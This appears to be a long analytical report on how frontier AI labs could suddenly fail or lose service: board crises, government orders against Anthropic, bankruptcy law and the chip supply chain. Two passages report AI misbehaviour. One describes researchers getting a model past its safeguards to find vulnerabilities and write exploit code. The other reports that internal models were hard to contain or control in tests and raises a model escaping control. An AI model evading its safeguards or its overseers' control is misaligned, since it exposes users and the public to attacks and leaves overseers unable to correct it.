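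| Night of the 21st | OpenAI announces Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo |

OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the companies, and he declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had made contact, and that he opposed a merger but the other directors were much more supportive. But Toner denied that she had arranged the call or that the others wanted a merger, as Marketing AI Institute reported.

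The staff letter decided the outcome. Sutskever, who sat on the board that had dismissed Altman, signed it, according to Lincoln Daily News. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The people who knew in advance when the dismissal would happen therefore badly misjudged what would follow. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI*, pointed out that Altman had earned his employees' loyalty over years and was very good at fights for corporate control. An outsider might have predicted the staff's reaction better than the board did, but outsiders did not know the dismissal was coming.

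Murati testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). She had complained about Altman's conduct and supplied screenshots, but she wanted him to stay. If the staff had followed him to Microsoft, OpenAI would probably have stopped competing at the frontier within weeks, much as Inflection did in March 2024.

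### What the markets showed about Altman

At least one market on Altman's tenure had opened before the crisis, on Manifold in September 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reported that the market's price held steady through October and then collapsed on the day of the dismissal. Sutskever had already taken his complaints to other directors in those weeks, but the price did not reflect this.

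More prediction markets on OpenAI's leadership opened after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Three days after the dismissal, Kalshi opened a contract on who would be the next chief executive. On Polymarket, the chance of Altman's return rose from 10% to 55% within 24 hours, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). He returned about a day later. The swing was reasonable because the staff revolt changed his chances by the hour, but it would have been little help to a customer deciding whether to switch suppliers.

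Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024* (2023) bars anyone who holds important non-public information about the outcome from trading. The rule protects other traders, but it excludes the four directors and Murati, whose knowledge would have made an early price informative.

Court cases are among the few threats to a lab's leadership that have a published timetable. In 2026, one gave traders in a similar market a visible reason to move the price. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for $150 billion and wanted it turned back into a nonprofit. During the trial in May, a Polymarket contract on Altman leaving before 2027 cost 23 cents, up six cents in a week, according to Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027*. Only about $3,300 was available to trade against, so the price was weak evidence. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

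### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic came with plenty of warning, because the two sides had spent months negotiating over the military's use of Claude, then the only AI model in its classified systems. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted every lawful use except the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement.

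On 16 February 2026 a senior official said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and would make sure the company was punished. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that governments usually reserve this penalty for foreign adversaries. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion yearly revenue. The larger danger was that companies working for the military might have to certify that they did not use Claude.

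Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday evening to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened to use either the designation or the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to take on defence contracts. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger and using the Act implies that the military can't do without it. A defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed Claude.

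The deadline was not extended. On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk, with six months to hand the work to another supplier. Hegseth also barred military contractors and their partners from doing any business with the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

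Hegseth's last sentence could have destroyed Anthropic, because Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing power, have military contracts. Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier if they had stopped supplying it.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that Hegseth had no authority to go so far. It argued that the statute covers only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter's wording matched the company's narrow reading, and that the law required the Pentagon to use the least restrictive means. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the handover and said Anthropic would sue.

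### Checking the prices against what happened

Anthropic had no public shares, but a contract on the trading site Ventuals tracked its expected value at a future listing. Astral Codex Ten reported that this value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

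Traders' valuation of Anthropic fell 14%, from $550 billion to $475 billion. This implies that they briefly gave Hegseth's broad version of the ban about a one-in-seven chance if they expected it to leave the company worthless, or two in seven if they expected the company to keep half its value. The recovery suggests they soon decided the broad version would not happen.

In the same post, Scott Alexander slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the Ventuals price showed no effect and that he thought the Polymarket price showed the same. The chance of missing $500 billion was 10% before the designation and 17% after the recovery.

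Traders were right that the designation would not sink Anthropic, but they greatly underestimated what the company would be worth. A funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, which settled the $500 billion question. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, and after the first day's trading it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, 2.7 times the value on Ventuals in early March. Nobody knows how much higher the figure would have been without the dispute.

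The court rulings fit the forecast less well. Alexander attributed the calm to Anthropic's good odds in court, with only a 28% chance that the designation would stick, and to the little damage it would do even if it stuck. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

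If the designation stands, a 28% forecast gets a log score of −1.27, worse than the −0.69 for a coin toss. One split result is too little evidence to judge the traders' skill. But Anthropic lost the main appeal and prospered anyway, which shows that the calm in March depended less on the courts than it seemed. Alexander's forecast was more useful. He put the damage at about 5% of the business from government contracts and perhaps another 5% from contractors' work. He also noticed that Claude rose from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first on the weekend after the designation, a benefit few people had expected.

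### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find and fix security flaws.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, including Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the US and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*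 (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

The concern was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so a forecaster would probably not have listed it first among those likely to get Claude switched off. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* (2026) gives a secondhand report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally raised the findings with the Treasury Secretary.

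Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It tested eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government has not published its side, and Anthropic had an interest in finding the problem minor. Anthropic also reported that the government's own AI testing centre had examined the safeguards and rated them extraordinarily strong.

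*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that experts reacted with disbelief. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less surprised, arguing that a company which describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually persuade a government that it is one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

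Most of the warning signs before the order were general. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use. Ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic's leaders therefore had better evidence than anyone outside the company, but they still called the order a misunderstanding.

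Someone was almost certain to find a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had written at the launch that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible. It was uncertain whether officials would respond to a narrow bypass by recalling the model, which they had never done before.

The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI said it would restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request, according to Newsday (2026). The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and customers got the model back on 1 July. In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and quick reports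 of serious bypasses.

For most customers this was not a sudden failure, because they had used Fable 5 for three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed, because their tools could stop working even if no one had chosen to depend on Fable. If the letter had covered every Claude model, it would have cut off hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening.

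### What lab staff can signal now

Lab employees are worried again, and this time some are speaking about it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both labs have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests there. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

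This evidence is better than anything outsiders had before November 2023, but it is hard to turn into a probability. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands. Like the public warning signs at FTX, it should change a forecast less than a specific complaint would, such as one about a test that went wrong.

Because staff at both labs share the fear, it also doesn't show which lab is in more danger. It raises the chance of a shock that hits both at once, which makes one company a less reliable backup for the other. The most likely result is a delayed release, which wouldn't take away any model customers already use. An unreleased model that leaked or escaped control would be more likely than a delay to lead to a government order against the released ones.

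California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI labs since January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing safety incidents, and only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

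Since Anthropic went public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected Anthropic employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a regulator or a supervisor. The SEC also pays tipsters 10% to 30% of large penalties, and this applies to private companies such as OpenAI if they mislead investors.

Neither SB 53 nor Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who goes to a reporter. They also wouldn't have covered most of Sutskever's memo, which was about a chief executive's honesty with colleagues rather than a catastrophe or fraud. A protected report usually stays confidential, so it may help a regulator act without giving forecasters any new information. Forecasters will probably keep depending on leaks from employees who feel safe enough to talk. OpenAI once discouraged departing staff from talking by threatening to take away their shares if they criticised the company, a practice it dropped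 after Vox exposed it in May 2024.

### Tension, trigger and date

| Shock | Tension | Trigger | Public notice of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Hidden inside the board | A private memo and a quarrel over a paper | None |
| Pentagon designation | Public for at least 11 days | Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions | Three days |
| Export order | Public since February | Amazon's report | None |

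The tension was the most predictable part, although in OpenAI's case only insiders could see it. A forecaster could have named the trigger and the date only in the Pentagon's case, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its mind and so had to make his threat before acting on it. The OpenAI directors and the Commerce Department had no such motive to give public notice. Sutskever thought a warning would let Altman stop the dismissal, and officials who think a model is dangerous have little reason to announce that it will soon be unavailable.

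Even a good forecast of the tension is little help in predicting the date. Suppose a forecaster in early June had estimated a 20% chance that the government would restrict an Anthropic model within a year. That is about 0.4% for any given week, so the forecaster would rightly have told a customer not to expect a restriction that week.

The yearly figure is still useful because governments have interrupted labs' services far more often than bankruptcy has. In at least five of the 40 lab-years since 2020, a government blocked a service or pushed a lab into withdrawing it: ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, Meta's AI features in Brazil in 2024, DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea in 2025, and in 2026 xAI's Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia and Anthropic's models in the United States. That is 12.5% per lab per year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 27%. Nearly all of these actions affected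 one country or one group of users, and only the June order switched a model off for everyone.

One worldwide shutdown in 40 lab-years would put the annual rate of such shutdowns nearer 2.5% per lab, with an interval from almost zero to 13%. The June order should raise the estimate, since officials now know that a single letter can cause a shutdown. The vetting agreements lower it, because a government that has tested a model before release has less reason to recall it afterwards.

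## What happens when an AI company runs out of money

No frontier lab has yet gone bankrupt, but labs' bills for computing power have grown so large that one disappointing year could start a financial crisis.

### How a lab gets into trouble

Data centres take years to build, and suppliers want a guaranteed customer before they borrow to build them, so a lab orders computing power years ahead. If its revenue then grows more slowly than planned, the bills stay the same. The lab has to ask investors for more money just when it has disappointed them. If they refuse, it cuts spending and asks suppliers to wait. After that, someone rescues the lab, buys it or hires its best people, or it files for bankruptcy.

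Anthropic's commitments grew while it was preparing to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended prospectus in November listed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after 30 September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. At that rate, the $81 billion Anthropic raised from its listing would cover the payments for about 14 months without any revenue.

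Some contracts are easier to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a deal under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. That would help Anthropic in a slump, but SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, could also withdraw the capacity.

### How long OpenAI's cash would last

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But at the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

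OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, meaning it will spend that much more cash than it takes in. That is about 80% above its earlier forecast, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion.

OpenAI's promises to suppliers barely appear on its balance sheet. At the end of March it had no debt but about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). In a July presentation, the company projected $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. It expected to burn only $278 billion itself because partners are financing much of the spending (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

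OpenAI's main backers are also its suppliers or depend heavily on its success. In March, Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, as part of a $122 billion round (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). However, $35 billion of Amazon's money will arrive only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technical milestone. In September, OpenAI tried to raise another $30 billion, but cut the target to $20 billion after weak demand. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) reported that investors were frustrated by OpenAI's opaque accounts. By early December, OpenAI had raised $11 billion, according to the Chinese news report *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦”* (凤凰网, 2026).

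Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much cash it has. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which could include things other than cash. The March round allows a rough check. Amazon paid $15 billion upfront, and if every other investor has paid in full, OpenAI has received $87 billion. Subtracting the $45 billion burn leaves $42 billion. To have $130 billion in cash now, it would have needed to start 2026 with about $88 billion, or $77 billion if the latest $11 billion has already arrived. Both look too high, since its largest earlier round was $40 billion. If it started the year with $40 billion, it now has roughly $80 billion.

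The table shows how long each amount would last if OpenAI raised no more money, burned cash at the same rate every month, and received its revenue as cash. The 2027 plan implies total spending of $145 billion ($105 billion of revenue plus $40 billion of burn). The equivalent for 2026 is $80 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly spending | Burn per month | Months with $130bn | Months with $80bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
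| $105bn (the plan) | $145bn | $3.3bn | 39 | 24 |
| $70bn (double 2026) | $145bn | $6.3bn | 21 | 13 |
| $50bn (the current rate) | $145bn | $7.9bn | 16 | 10 |
| $50bn | $80bn (same as 2026) | $2.5bn | 52 | 32 |

If revenue stays flat and OpenAI spends as planned, it will run out of money in 10 to 16 months. It would last longer if it could hold spending at the 2026 level. Whether it can depends mainly on how much of the extra $65 billion in its plan it has already promised to pay, which is unknown. OpenAI might also lose its place at the frontier if it held spending flat, since rivals would keep spending more.

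OpenAI has recently been burning cash faster than the plan for 2027 assumes. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a total of $45 billion for the year means an average of $4.6 billion a month from April to December.

OpenAI's emergency funds would not last long. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Closes $122B, Scales Compute Strategy Across Clouds and Chips* (2026) mentions a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would cover less than three weeks of cash burn in the worst case. Amazon's $35 billion would add more than four months, but going public to get it would be hardest in a slump, when OpenAI would need the money. A crisis would begin well before the cash ran out, because suppliers would ask for payment in advance and staff would start to leave.

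None of this makes failure likely within a year. A company whose revenue has almost tripled in a year can usually raise money at some price, so a cash shortage shows up first as a lower valuation. Investors still value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

### Rescues without a court filing

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of money without going bankrupt. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly had less than $5 million of revenue, lost more than $30 million and owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and others. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned that March. In June new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from another $300 million of future payments.

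The suppliers' choice made sense. A bankrupt Stability would have paid them little, and they could rent the same chips to someone else.

Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, less than a year before its hiring deal with Microsoft. Microsoft's payment reportedly returned investors' money with a small profit. Inflection survived as a smaller business that sells AI tools to companies. A deal like this takes only weeks, doesn't need a judge's approval and lets the buyer leave unwanted contracts with the old company. The UK's competition regulator still treated the Microsoft deal as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 after an investigation.

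OpenAI's suppliers would have similar reasons to negotiate, but on a much larger scale. Amazon and Microsoft could afford to help, but Oracle and SoftBank might not be able to. The price of insuring Oracle's and SoftBank's debts has already risen sharply. If Microsoft or Amazon hired most of OpenAI's staff, antitrust regulators would look much harder at the deal than they did when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's.

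### Bankruptcy step by step

A US company can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating, usually under its existing managers, while it reorganises or sells itself. It can instead file under Chapter 7, in which a court-supervised trustee takes over and closes it down. Either filing immediately stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing property.

Whoever runs the bankrupt company controls the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The files are often stored on a cloud provider's servers, but this does not give the provider any right to use them.

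Companies protect weights mainly as trade secrets, because copyright and patents suit them poorly. A US appeals court ruled in 2025 that nobody can register a copyright in a work that a machine generated without a human author, and training produces the weights automatically. A patent would require the company to publish how its invention works. But a trade secret lasts only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that a company in distress may already have cut its security staff. Such cuts would weaken the weights' legal protection and make them easier to steal.

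A lab that serves hundreds of millions of people needs cash for servers every day. Lenders to bankrupt companies usually want their assets as security, and *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, points out that this is hard to provide when it is unclear what the company owns. The paper covers businesses that adapt or rent other companies' models. A frontier lab owns its weights, so it should find borrowing easier, although a model loses value quickly as newer ones appear.

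**Contracts.** In bankruptcy, the company can keep the contracts it wants and reject the rest. This is the biggest attraction of filing for a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing commitments. Suppliers can claim damages for rejected contracts, but they share whatever is left with other unsecured creditors. If unsecured claims totaled $300 billion and $60 billion was available, each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar.

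Licences for training data, software or patents are harder to keep. Federal law generally stops a company from transferring a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence without the owner's consent. Federal courts in California, and in Delaware, where many large companies file, also stop a bankrupt company from keeping such a licence for its own use if the owner objects. A lab in San Francisco could therefore need the agreement of every publisher whose data it licensed. Courts in New England let a bankrupt company keep the licence if it does not plan to transfer it.

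A bankrupt AI company usually sells its assets at an auction that a judge has to approve, and the buyer takes them free of most old debts. But Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that if the lab trained its model on copied books without permission, the buyer could face new copyright claims for running it. No court has decided whether a model becomes unusable if the licences for its training data end.

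**Customers' data.** A bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. An independent ombudsman reports to the judge but has no veto, according to Spencer Fane. The genetic testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025, when it sold millions of customers' data to a nonprofit linked to its founder. The court held that state privacy laws still applied, and that only the formal privacy policy on the day it filed for bankruptcy counted, not other promises on the company's website.

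If an AI lab goes bankrupt, customers who have licensed a copy of its model weights can probably keep using them, because bankruptcy law protects licensees of trade secrets. Most customers have no copy and send requests to the lab's servers instead. If the lab rejects their contract, they lose the service and become creditors. The law firm Baker Donelson recommends that customers negotiate escrow in advance, so that a third party holds the weights and releases them if the lab becomes insolvent. A frontier lab is unlikely to agree, because an extra copy increases the risk of theft. Builder.ai's bankruptcy, the best-known of an AI company so far, settled little of this because the case was mainly about inflated sales.

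### Which safety commitments survive

A buyer of the company's shares takes over the whole company, including its contracts and duties, while a buyer in a bankruptcy auction usually takes only selected assets. The table shows what would probably happen to a lab's safety commitments in such an auction.

| Commitment | After a sale of the assets |
|---|---|
| Export controls on the model | Apply to any buyer |
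| California's SB 53 | Applies to a buyer that trains frontier models and has over $500 million of revenue |
| Testing agreements with a government | End unless the buyer takes them over |
| Published safety policies | End unless the buyer adopts them |
| Control by a nonprofit foundation or a trust | Stays with the old company |

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that buys a failing lab and already trains frontier models could replace the lab's framework with its own weaker one. A buyer that has never trained a model and only runs the purchased one might not be covered by the law.

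The 23andMe ruling is discouraging for anyone relying on published safety policies. Congress wrote special rules for personal data, but even under those rules, general statements on a website did not restrict the sale. No equivalent rules cover promises about dangerous capabilities or testing before release. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models only for as long as the company exists, so a bankruptcy could end that commitment without anyone breaking it.

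A hiring deal can also weaken commitments because they stay with the company when its staff leave. Inflection signed the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in July 2023, and they stayed with Inflection when its staff moved to Microsoft, though Microsoft had separately signed them too.

The US government could block some buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases, and the president can forbid them on national security grounds. Antitrust agencies can challenge a sale to a competitor, although in bankruptcy their first review normally lasts 15 days instead of 30. The Commerce Department can restrict who uses a model, as it did with Fable 5.

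None of these powers applies to a rich American buyer with no interest in safety. The judge mainly considers how much creditors will receive, so a careless buyer could probably beat a careful one by bidding more. A lab's managers can argue that another bid is better overall, and state attorneys general can object, as they did in 23andMe's bankruptcy. Congress could solve most of this problem by amending the Bankruptcy Code to require any buyer of frontier weights to meet the seller's security standards, much as it added protections for personal data.

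### Does a failing lab take more risks?

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof", and economists have long argued that such companies take too little care. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies this argument to AI. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any lab could pay.

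Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage, so it is worth buying. A lab worth $1 trillion would have to pay for the damage itself, so it has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. A lab worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion. The safeguard would save it an expected 0.5% of that, or $100 million, which is far less than the $1 billion cost, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

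A struggling lab also has more to gain from taking risks. If it would otherwise fail next year, releasing a model early might save it, and its shareholders lose nothing extra if the release goes badly.

There is some evidence from other industries that companies short of money take less care over safety. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. But managers of a struggling lab still care about their reputations and can go to prison, and a lab short of cash can afford fewer dangerous experiments. The difference between rich and poor labs may also be smaller than the airline evidence suggests, because courts have hardly tested whether a lab must pay when someone misuses its model. A rich lab that does not expect to be held liable also has little financial reason to buy safeguards. The more immediate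 danger is probably that a lab that has to cut costs quickly may cut the staff who test and guard its models.

Friedman proposes that if one lab causes a catastrophe and cannot pay, the other frontier labs should cover the rest. Riskier labs would owe a larger share, based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Victims would receive more, and each lab would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them. US nuclear law already requires every reactor operator to contribute, up to a fixed limit per reactor, when an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers.

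Friedman's proposal would make rival labs pay for damage only after the responsible lab has spent everything it has. This is Friedman's main answer to the objection that labs would take more risks if their rivals covered some of the damage. Society already bears the costs beyond what the lab can pay, so the proposal would move them from victims to companies that can help reduce them.

For anyone worried about sudden failures, the plan's bigger weakness is that one lab's disaster could bankrupt several others. In the example, a lab worth $20 billion would leave its rivals to pay $480 billion, just as investors were abandoning AI companies. A fixed limit on each lab's contribution, as in the nuclear scheme, would reduce this danger but leave more victims unpaid. The plan also depends on courts holding labs liable, and collecting from foreign labs would be hard.

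### Would a government rescue a large lab?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place.

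The best argument against rescuing a lab is that most of its customers can switch to a rival model within days or weeks, whereas a failed bank's depositors cannot get their money from another bank. A promise of rescue would also encourage investors to fund labs that spend recklessly, and taxpayers would be protecting some of the richest investors in the world.

The main argument for rescuing a failing lab concerns who would otherwise get its models. Friedman suggests that keeping the lab running may sometimes be better, for example if it is close to a major safety breakthrough or if less scrupulous companies or foreign rivals would acquire its staff and technology. Some users also cannot switch quickly, as the Pentagon's six-month handover from Claude showed.

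A government could keep a failed lab's service running without rescuing its shareholders. In 2009 the US Treasury financed General Motors through bankruptcy. The company left court after 40 days and kept making cars, the old shareholders lost almost everything, and taxpayers lost about $11 billion. The same approach would keep a lab's servers running and its weights guarded while officials chose a buyer. For OpenAI, this would cost up to $8 billion a month in the worst case above, though a lab in bankruptcy could reduce the cost by stopping the training of new models and rejecting many of its contracts.

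A government would probably let a single lab fail if Google, Anthropic and others could serve its customers, especially if Microsoft or Amazon wanted to buy what remained. It would be much more likely to intervene if several labs failed together and caused cloud companies and their lenders to fail too. A safety organisation that depends on one lab should therefore not count on the government to rescue that lab.

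## Failures in the chip supply chain

A customer who loses one lab can switch to another, unless all the labs run short of chips at once. The leading US labs run their models on chips that TSMC makes, whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed them. A long stoppage at TSMC would therefore affect all of these labs.

### From ASML's machines to Nvidia's chips

Chipmaking at the frontier takes five main steps, and at two of them almost everything depends on one company.

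| Step | Who does it | If the main supplier stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, a Dutch company | Nobody else sells them, but installed machines would run until they needed ASML's parts |
| Printing the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind in volume | Designers would need a year or more to adapt a chip for another factory |
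| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The other two could help if they had spare capacity |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Other packaging firms could take over some of the work |
| Designing the processor | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others | Buyers could choose another design, but TSMC would probably make that too |

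Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. Google's share may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google chips shipped through Broadcom, which helps design them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. This growth makes Google less dependent on Nvidia but doesn't reduce its dependence on TSMC.

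TSMC's rivals have caught up somewhat in technology, but matching its volume would be harder. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with their newest "2-nanometre" processes in early 2026, before TSMC did. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its monthly target to 165,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) for its 3-nanometre process alone. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found that advanced chipmaking was already short of capacity, so rivals have little to spare.

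### Why bankruptcy is a small risk

TSMC made a profit of NT$763 billion on revenue of NT$1,494 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). A company that keeps half its revenue as profit is unlikely to run out of money soon. The price of insuring Nvidia's debt also implies little risk of default.

Memory makers have been more fragile because memory prices fall steeply in a slump. The German company Qimonda became insolvent in January 2009 and shut its Dresden factory within about three months. Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in February 2012, but its factories kept running and Micron bought it the next year.

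Intel is the best recent example of an advanced chipmaker in financial trouble. It fell behind TSMC in manufacturing in the late 2010s, then spent heavily on new factories that attracted few outside customers. In 2024 it lost $18.8 billion, stopped paying a dividend, cut about 15% of its staff and pushed out its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid out. The government also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

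Intel declined gradually rather than failing suddenly. It kept shipping chips throughout, and its customers had years of notice. The rescue suggests that the US government would not let the country's last advanced chipmaker close, but the government has not promised to rescue any AI lab.

### Fires, earthquakes and shortages of materials

| Shock | What stopped | Recovery | Effect on chip supply |
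|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, Texas freeze | Samsung's factory in Austin | About six weeks | Worsened an existing shortage |
| March 2021, fire | Renesas's factory at Naka, Japan | Restart in four weeks, full capacity in three months | Carmakers ran short |
| April 2024, Taiwan earthquake | Several TSMC factories | Most machines within a day, nearly all within three days | TSMC lost about NT$3 billion |
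| September 2024, Hurricane Helene | Quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | First mine restarted in about two weeks | No visible effect |
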